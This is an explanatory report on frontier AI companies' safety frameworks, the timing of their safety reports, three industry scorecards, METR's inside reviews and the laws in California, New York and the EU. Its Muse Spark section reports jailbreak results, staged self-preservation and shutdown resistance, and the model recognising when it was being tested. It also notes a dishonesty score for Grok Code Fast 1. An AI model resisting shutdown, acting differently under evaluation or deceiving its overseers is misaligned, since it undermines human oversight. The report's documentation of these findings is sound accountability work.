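Fortune (2026) reported that Meta Superintelligence Labs released Muse Spark, Meta's next major model, on 8 April 2026, after spending nine months rebuilding the company's AI systems from scratch. People could use Muse Spark through Meta AI, the company's assistant, but could not download it as they could Llama 4.

Zuckerberg had signaled this change in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Safety is a legitimate reason for the change, because a company can monitor and update a model only while it runs on the company's own computers. Meta may also have wanted to protect an expensive product from competitors. Either way, outsiders could no longer test Meta's best model on their own machines and depended more on what Meta published.

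Meta revised its safety framework on the same day and renamed it the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. In its announcement, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), it called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous". The main changes in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* were these:

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Hacking; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
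| Rule for "high" risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Rule for "critical" risk | "Stop development" | "Develop with mitigations" |
| Who decides on release | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Safety reports | Plans to keep sharing model cards and papers | A report for each frontier release |
| Open release | "We intend to continue" | No general promise |

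The new rules for high and critical risk look like a retreat. Three months later, a panel that assessed AI companies for the Future of Life Institute called the industry's changes to its safety frameworks "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

For high-risk models, mostly the wording has changed. Both versions allow Meta to release such a model once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. For critical-risk models, the new version still restricts further development, since Meta must first finish its risk assessments and have working safeguards. But Meta used to tell staff to "stop development" when a model reached that level, and it now tells them to "develop with mitigations", which assumes that they will find a way to continue.

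Other changes made the framework stricter. A model now counts as critical if continued development alone could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, even if the model would not "uniquely enable" one. Meta also partly closed the loophole about rivals' models. It now judges whether a catastrophe would be new by comparing it with what people could do without general-purpose AI, so a danger from Meta's model can still count as new even if another company's model already poses it. One part of the definition of critical risk still uses the word "uniquely".

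Meta also addressed several complaints that critics had made about other companies. It promised to assess the risks of using its models internally and to give the authorities a summary "as appropriate". Zach Stein-Perlman had raised this problem in the dispute over Google. Meta's reports are to cover how much time and effort the tests took, which would help settle claims like those CNBC's sources had made. Meta also promised to publish a "model spec" that describes how it wants each frontier model to behave. If the spec is detailed enough, outsiders will be able to learn from it, rather than from a leak, what Meta's chatbots may say to a child.

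Meta assigns responsibility more clearly than xAI, whose latest framework names nobody. But Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk reports to the Chief AI Officer, the post Alexandr Wang took when he joined to run Meta Superintelligence Labs, so the person in charge of safety answers to the person in charge of building the models. Meta also lists its "mandatory risk review process for new launches" as a safeguard, and this appears to be the process it had planned to automate.

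In its new framework, Meta sets no deadline for safety reports but promises them "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, 20 days after the model's release. Built In's *Muse Spark Is Meta's Biggest AI Bet Yet* still described the report as "upcoming" after the launch. Google took about as long to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

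The report is more than 150 pages long, and in it Meta answers the question about weapons that the Llama 4 card had left open. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would materially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, so it rated the model high-risk. It then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up systems to detect people who kept trying. With these safeguards in place, Meta revised the rating to "moderate or lower" and approved the release.

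Meta published bad results alongside good ones:

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of dangerous biology requests (higher is safer) | 98.0% | 75.4% | 95.4% | 59.2% |
| Success of persistent jailbreak attempts (lower is safer) | 44.6% | 37.6% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| Compliance with harmful tasks as an agent (lower is safer) | 26.0% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 21.6% |

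Muse Spark was the best of the four at refusing a dangerous biology question, but attackers who adapted their approach over several messages often got it to break Meta's content rules more generally. Meta described its results for attacks on agents as a baseline for the future, because most of those attacks assumed a model with access to a user's other software, which Muse Spark did not yet have. In staged tests, the model also showed some tendency towards self-preservation and resisting shutdown, which Meta considered acceptable for now.

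Apollo Research, an outside tester that Meta named, found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had tested. Meta examined 20 evaluations and found that this awareness had affected the model's behavior in three, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. It conceded in a footnote that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioral tests alone cannot rule this out.

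Meta wrote a separate safety report, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, for a version of Muse Spark that sets several AI agents to work on one problem. Meta found that this version had the same risk levels as the original. Google, by contrast, had promised only one detailed report per model family.

Meta published the report on the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, on 9 July 2026. Meta (2026) again rated the model high-risk before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. Loss of control was the only area that Meta described as moderate before safeguards. This implies that the model's hacking ability rose from "moderate or lower" in April to high within about three months.

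## Scorecards of how well companies kept their promises

Researchers have published three scorecards that rate many AI companies using the same questions. One measures how well companies kept their White House promises. The others are the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. OpenAI was the first company to lose critics' trust, yet it scores above Google and Meta in the White House study, and above Google, Meta and xAI in the Safety Index.

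### The White House study

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues published scores for all 16 companies that had made the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording.

A company got a point only if its own public documents, gathered up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. News reports, leaks and outside analysis did not count, so companies could control their scores by deciding what to publish. Two of the four authors separately judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and all four settled the rest by discussion.

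The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0%, and Apple had the lowest, at 13.3%. OpenAI, Google and Meta earned their points as follows:

| Commitment | Points available | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
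| Marking AI-generated images and audio | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Public reports | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **30** | **25** | **23** | **20** |
| **Score** | | **83.3%** | **76.7%** | **66.7%** |

OpenAI led overall, but on public reporting, the promise at the centre of the 2025 disputes, Google scored higher and Meta scored the same. OpenAI lost points because it had not fully described the limitations of its o1 model and its usage policies listed forbidden uses but not suitable ones. Google lost one point because it described outside testing of Gemini without giving the results, an omission critics complained about again in 2025.

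OpenAI's lead came from the other promises. For example, only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release.

One of the points that Google and Meta lost is debatable. Under the White House text, companies could either set up rewards for reporting flaws in AI systems or add those systems to an existing rewards programme. Wang and colleagues scored each option as a separate indicator, so Google and Meta, which both added AI to existing programmes, each lost a point for not starting new ones. With that point, Google would have scored 80%.

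In the seventh commitment, companies promised to empower "trust and safety teams", without defining what that meant. Wang and colleagues passed a company on this indicator if its documents identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Google did so because its Trust and Safety team carried out ethics reviews and impact assessments before products launched. OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee, but it failed because the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team.

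This is a fair reading of a vague promise, but it makes the result depend partly on what a company calls its staff. A committee that can stop a release might protect the public better than a trust and safety team that can't, and a yes-or-no score doesn't show the difference. Wang and colleagues themselves questioned whether commitments this vague are meaningful.

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Elsewhere the paper gives the same average as 22.9%. The difference seems to come from Palantir, a data company that got full marks by default in the detailed tables because it does not build frontier models. If Palantir gets zero, the average falls to 17%. Both figures are low, but companies have a decent reason to reveal little about their security, since the details could help a thief.

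### What the White House scores leave out

The study measures what companies disclosed, which can differ from how safely they behaved. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations. The researchers gave credit for such steps even when a company's other actions worked against the same goal, and they noted that Meta's encrypted messaging hinders the detection of child abuse. No company would voluntarily have published rules like Meta's on chatbots and children, so the researchers could not have found them by studying disclosures.

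A low score can also be misleading, because only the sixth commitment, on public reports, required companies to publish anything. A company could have kept its other promises without writing about it and still scored zero.

The evidence also stops just before the disputes of 2025. Wang and colleagues scored OpenAI on o1, Google on Gemini 1.0 and Meta on Llama 3.3. Google got a point for reporting its safety evaluations, but released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report less than three months after the cut-off. OpenAI's scores predate its late system card for Deep Research and its decision not to publish one for GPT-4.1. xAI has no score because it never made the White House commitments, so a company that kept half its promises looks worse in this study than one that made none.

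It is also unclear how much the promises changed companies' behavior. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the early signatories' business practices. If so, some of the high scores reflect things the companies would have done anyway.

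### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin made a much larger donation in 2021. Despite Musk's donation, his company xAI fails the institute's latest scorecard.

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its *AI Safety Index*, in November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. For the July 2026 edition, staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a company survey, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded each company from A to F in each area. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

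The first edition covered six companies. A forum post that quotes IEEE Spectrum's coverage, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, gives Anthropic a C and the other five D+ or lower, with Meta failing outright. The table compares that edition with the latest two, and breaks down the newest grades by area:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
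| Overall, 2024 | C | D+ or lower | D+ or lower | F | D+ or lower |
| Overall, December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C | D | D |
| **Overall, July 2026** | **C+** | **C** | **C** | **D+** | **F** |
| Score, July 2026 (A is 4.0) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
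| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

Meta has improved most, from a failing grade in 2024 to fourth place in July 2026. The institute credited it with a more detailed safety framework and with paying outsiders who find flaws that could lead to catastrophe. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the last two editions. The institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and criticised it for not testing how much its models could speed up AI research.

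It also objected that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its limits to a decision about release. This was too harsh about xAI's written policy, because the company had not yet dropped its two numerical rules for release when the institute stopped collecting evidence. But xAI had already broken one of them, so the criticism was right about how little the rules constrained the company.

Small changes in grades between editions mean little. For July 2026 the institute added two indicators, on how companies respond to serious incidents and on military use, so the lower grades for OpenAI and xAI may partly reflect these new questions rather than worse conduct. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger limit, a finding that depends less on exact grades. Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary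 system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

The weighting is the index's weakest point. Each expert decides how much each piece of evidence matters, and outsiders cannot recalculate the result because the individual grades are secret. Someone who thinks human extinction is very unlikely might also object to including existential safety among the six areas, since every company does badly there. Removing it would raise most of the grades, but OpenAI would still rank ahead of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in that order.

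Another problem is that the information-sharing area rewards companies for cooperating with the institute. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which is closer to a political position than a safety practice. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic answered the 2026 survey, but xAI did not, so it lost marks and also gave the panel less evidence to judge it on.

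eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use, because they combine technical tests with governance and transparency. A customer choosing between two chatbots would learn little from the difference between a C and a C+.

The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, wants the grades to lead to regulation. After the December 2025 edition, he told Fortune (2025) that reviewers had found it "jarring" that companies pursuing superintelligence had no plan for managing it safely, and he blamed a lack of regulation. Because the institute advocates regulation, it has some reason to grade self-governance strictly. This does not make its evidence wrong, particularly as the July 2026 edition sets the evidence out in full.

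### Stanford's transparency index

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index with researchers from other universities. The index uses 100 indicators covering how a company builds its model, how the model works and how people use it. Some indicators concern risks, but many cover other matters, such as the copyright status of training data and the workers who prepare it.

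Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported scores for ten companies in the index's first edition, in 2023. The highest were between 47 and 54 out of 100. The eight companies scored again in 2024 gained 19 points on average, although OpenAI gained only one. Much of the rise came from the scoring process, in which the index's team asked companies for information. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) found that each company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average.

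That is evidence that a scorecard can change behavior, at least when the change is easy for a company to make. But the effect did not last across the industry. The average score in December 2025 was 40, which Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes as a significant fall from the year before.

Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators harder, so that companies could no longer get a point for a disclosure too vague to be useful. It also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and newcomers that disclose little would lower the average even if every other company's score stayed the same. So the lower average can't show that any particular company became more secretive.

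The companies also cooperated to different degrees. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Google (Gemini 2.5), OpenAI (o3) and Meta (Llama 4) among seven companies that submitted their own reports. CRFM had to write the reports for xAI and Anthropic itself. Anthropic's absence from the seven is surprising because it gets the best grade for information sharing in the Safety Index. xAI's report covers Grok 3, so it has no bearing on the system card missing for Grok 4 in July 2025.

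The score is a count of indicators, so disclosing how a company pays its data workers can add as much to it as disclosing a test for weapons risks. That suits an index of general transparency, which matters to artists and workers as well as to people worried about catastrophes, but it makes the total a poor guide to whether a company kept its safety promises.

The White House study and the transparency index are also not fully independent of each other. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both, and the White House study borrowed its method from the index. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) disclosed this in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and said that the scores were already final and that Bommasani had independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

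### Why OpenAI scores well

The events that damaged OpenAI's reputation in 2024 barely affected its White House score, although they happened well before the study's cut-off. The White House commitments did not cover OpenAI's pledge of computing power to the Superalignment team or former employees' freedom to criticise the company. OpenAI still earned the point for advancing safety research in the year it dissolved the team, because of its Preparedness Framework.

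The Safety Index covers how companies treat staff who speak out, and OpenAI still scores higher than Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI on governance. The scandal over OpenAI's non-disparagement terms may be part of the reason, because it forced the company to release most former employees from them. By 2026 the institute behind the index was criticizing Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and, it said, suppressing dissent in other ways.

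A larger reason is that people lose trust in a company when it does less than they expected, whereas a scorecard compares what companies have done and published. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and made specific safety pledges, so its failures came as a shock. xAI had promised much less. OpenAI could therefore disappoint its supporters more than xAI did and still publish better safety reports.

Its lead is not large, however. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C in July 2026. The institute advised OpenAI, among other things, to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the company's risk ratings. As long as executives have that power, a well-documented risk rating does not guarantee that the company will act on it.

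### Reviewers with access to internal data

All three scorecards depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. Outside reviewers can instead work inside the company, as METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, has done several times in 2026.

METR's most detailed review was of Anthropic, the company with the best grade in the Safety Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

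METR tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models improve faster has less time to test each one. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

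Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the underlying pace had not changed, apart from one jump. Anthropic's unreleased models made that argument much harder to sustain, but none of the three scorecards could have detected this.

Inside access also let METR contradict Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought those models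 might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

However, readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, since helping rivals move faster would worsen the problem METR was studying. Outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more.

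METR had negotiated some protection against misleading cuts by Anthropic. It could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. xAI, by contrast, had cut the British government testers' findings from its Grok 4 model card without telling readers.

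This kind of review does not always need heavy cuts. In February and March 2026, METR examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. The November review probably needed more cuts because it concerned how Anthropic develops its models, which competitors would most like to know.

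Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the November review but wished it had removed less. Kelsey Piper, the reporter who had exposed OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024, proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz backed the idea. A subpoena could give legislators the missing evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

Voluntary reviews also cover only the companies that agree to them, and xAI was not among the four in METR's report. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House's AI task force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

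## Laws that turned safety reporting into a duty

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety report by the day they release a new frontier model. None of the White House, G7 or Seoul promises set such a deadline. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. The European Union can impose much larger fines, but companies there report mainly to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary.

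### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The computing threshold is a clearer test than those in the White House and Seoul promises, which compared a model with its rivals. But outsiders often can't apply it, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they used.

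A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework and comply with it, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally;
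- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

A model card or system card can serve as the transparency report. The company may redact it, for instance to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework.

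The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Act also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or other serious crime by the model, or a model escaping control.

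SB 53 also gave employees some of what the "Right to Warn" signatories had requested in 2024. Large developers must have an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns and must send monthly updates to anyone who raises one. Companies may not punish staff who work on critical safety risks for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. These protections don't cover reports to the press. But the law also makes it illegal in California for a large developer to ignore its own safety framework, which helps address the signatories' complaint that ordinary whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal acts.

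### New York's RAISE Act

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York treated it as one. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, because she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", a phrase quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

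The amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced much of its text with language from California's law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). New York now uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Developers will have to publish a safety framework and, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, a transparency report.

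New York's law differs from California's SB 53 mainly in who enforces it. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law alongside the attorney general, and the department can write further rules. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable general power. If companies start publishing reports that satisfy the law's wording but reveal little, New York can respond without passing a new law.

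### The European rules

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to general-purpose models sold or offered free in the EU, wherever the developer is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

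These duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, 3% is more than $10 billion. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter mostly concerns technical documents for regulators and businesses that build on a model. The safety chapter covers the matters in dispute in 2025. A company that signs it must write a safety framework and give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model by the time the model reaches the market, although the company can get a short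 extension by submitting an interim version. It must also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. It has to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Signing is optional, and the three companies criticised in 2025 each made a different choice:

- **Google signed the whole code**, as OpenAI did. It announced its decision on 30 July 2025 but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe, particularly if they departed from EU copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets.
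- **xAI signed only the safety and security chapter**, a day later. It said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright chapter overreached.
- **Meta refused to sign.** Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said on 18 July that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He also pointed to European companies that had asked for a delay.

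Meta must still obey the Act and find its own way to prove that it does. The same is true of xAI on transparency and copyright. xAI's decision to accept the chapter on safety reports is surprising, because it had released Grok 4 without a safety report three weeks earlier. It published its Grok 4 model card and final framework within another three weeks. The code may have prompted this, but public criticism and xAI's own missed deadline are equally good explanations.

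The code has also influenced what companies write for other governments. Its safety chapter specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Meta added loss of control to its framework in April 2026, even though it had rejected the code. OpenAI used all four risks in the framework it published for California in May, and xAI added manipulation to its framework in June.

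### Whether the 2025 lapses led to these laws

Much of this legislation predates the lapses. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and experts were drafting the Act's code of practice before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, eleven weeks before that release.

Senator Scott Wiener added the reporting duties to SB 53 on 9 July, the same day xAI released Grok 4. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he attributed them to a group of experts whom Newsom had convened in 2024 after vetoing a tougher bill. He said the bill would "codify" voluntary promises, with a link to the Seoul commitments, and create a level playing field. He also described the safety practices of several Californian developers as industry-leading, which suggests that the bill was not meant to punish them for broken promises.

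The best official evidence of a link between the companies' reporting lapses and the Act is in the Act's findings, where legislators wrote that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". They did not name a company or an incident, but by then the description fitted Google, xAI and Meta, as well as OpenAI in the case of GPT-4.1.

At least one of SB 53's backers also knew about the Gemini case and thought it serious. The California Legislature's analysis lists three groups as the bill's source, including the Secure AI Project, whose co-founder Thomas Woodside had complained in April 2025 that Google had published no dangerous-capability results for ten months. The lapses probably made it easier to argue for a law, but the claim that they caused it is an inference.

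### How the laws would have applied to the four cases

The table applies each law as if it had been in force at the time. New York's amended law is close enough to California's that the results should be similar.

| Case | California and New York | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's late card | Probably a breach | Report due to the regulator, perhaps a summary for the public |
| Grok 4's missing card | Almost certainly a breach | Report due to the regulator, perhaps a summary for the public |
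| Grok Code Fast 1's breach of xAI's limit | A breach if the model was large enough | The same |
| Llama 4's thin card | Not covered | Probably not covered |

Google's "experimental" label would have done little to exempt Gemini 2.5 Pro from SB 53's reporting requirement. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, unless the "primary purpose" of that access is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could argue that its users were helping it evaluate Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most people use a free chatbot app for their own tasks. Google would therefore have had to publish a report on 25 March, 22 days before it did. Its first model card would also have been inadequate, because it contained no results on catastrophic risks.

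Google could still have complied with the Act without testing the new model. The Act requires a summary of assessments carried out under the company's own framework, and Google's alert thresholds allow it to rely on an older model's results for a while. It could therefore have reported that Gemini 2.0 was safe enough to make tests of Gemini 2.5 unnecessary. Critics would have learned on launch day what they spent months trying to find out. Google would also have had to disclose how far outside evaluators took part, though not their names.

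Grok 4 is a simpler case, because xAI released the model to subscribers and developers with no report. Together with affiliates such as X, xAI easily exceeded SB 53's revenue threshold. It has not published the model's training compute, but it trained Grok 4 in one of the world's largest AI data centres. The law would not have covered Grok's praise of Hitler, its searches for Musk's opinions or its companion mode, because none of these is a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

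In principle, SB 53 adds most to the voluntary system in the case of Grok Code Fast 1. xAI's framework set a limit of 50% on dishonesty, and the model scored 71.9%. California can now penalize a company for breaking its own framework, whereas in August 2025 the only consequence was criticism. But the duty applies to frontier models, and a small, cheap coding model may not have used enough computing power to qualify as one. xAI could also have cited its framework's exception for releases whose benefits outweigh a bad result.

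A more serious gap is that SB 53 lets a company replace a precise rule with a vague one, as long as it publishes the change and a justification. xAI dropped both of its numerical limits in June 2026, six months after the law took effect. The law makes precise promises legally risky, and a company that promises only "acceptable" risk is much harder to sue, though fear of a fine was probably not why xAI dropped its limits.

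Llama 4 would have fallen below California's threshold. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, the word or part of a word that a model processes. Meta's figures for Scout are 17 billion active parameters and about 40 trillion tokens, which gives 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a twenty-fifth of the threshold. Maverick used about half as many. Meta also used a much larger unreleased model to train Maverick, but that model's entire training run took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, still below California's threshold. Maverick would exceed the EU's threshold if all of those operations counted toward its total, but it is doubtful that they would.

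Exempting models well behind the frontier makes sense, although a weak safety report matters more for an openly released model like Llama 4. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller models might pose catastrophic risks in future and told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

### Late reports since the law took effect

Three releases in 2026, when SB 53 was in force, again raised the question of whether companies publish safety reports on time. Meta's safety report on Muse Spark is dated 20 days after the model's release, xAI's card for Grok 4.5 came six days late, and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon came 13 days after its cybersecurity partners got access.

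None of these gaps proves a violation. The companies may have published the required summaries elsewhere on the day. Google could say its partners were mainly evaluating Argon, but the exception would probably not apply if the partners were using it to defend their customers' computers. xAI and Meta can't make that argument because their models were generally available. Meta's framework sets no deadline, so following it would not be enough to satisfy the law.

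### The case for leaving companies to write the rules

The strongest argument for voluntary rules is that nobody yet knows which safety tests are right. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls this an evidence dilemma, because governments that act early may entrench bad policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report defends SB 53 as a compromise in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the state checks their claims. Co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is not a detached judge of this approach, because he helped lead the working group that proposed it to California and has since joined Anthropic.

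xAI's framework is a good example of what they want to avoid. In 2025 xAI used an honesty test as its only numerical measure of loss of control, and critics objected that the test had almost nothing to do with the danger. If a legislature had written that test into law, every developer might still be running it. Google changed the automated tests behind its safety scores within weeks of publishing its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would be difficult if each change needed a vote.

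Voluntary promises are also quicker to obtain than laws. The White House secured its first commitments in July 2023, two and a half years before SB 53 took effect. By November 2025, Google and xAI had started publishing some reports on release day, though no American law yet required it. But companies could anticipate the law, and the EU's duties already applied, so public pressure alone doesn't explain the change.

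However, scientific uncertainty affects what to test and how to interpret the results. It doesn't justify publishing a finished report three weeks late or hiding whether a government has tested a model. SB 53 sensibly leaves the science largely to the companies and regulates disclosure, though a company can still choose easy tests.

### First disputes under SB 53

The first prominent accusation came in September 2026, when the Midas Project, the watchdog that had caught xAI missing its deadline, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had promised in its California framework to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of the four risks, but it published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

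OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explained how its practices matched specific legal requirements. That may be enough for hacking, where OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, "critical". It isn't enough for loss of control, because according to the Midas Project the older framework contains no assessment of that risk. Either OpenAI assigned the tiers but left them out of its reports, which would be a reporting failure, or it never assigned them, which would be a failure to follow its framework, and SB 53 penalises both.

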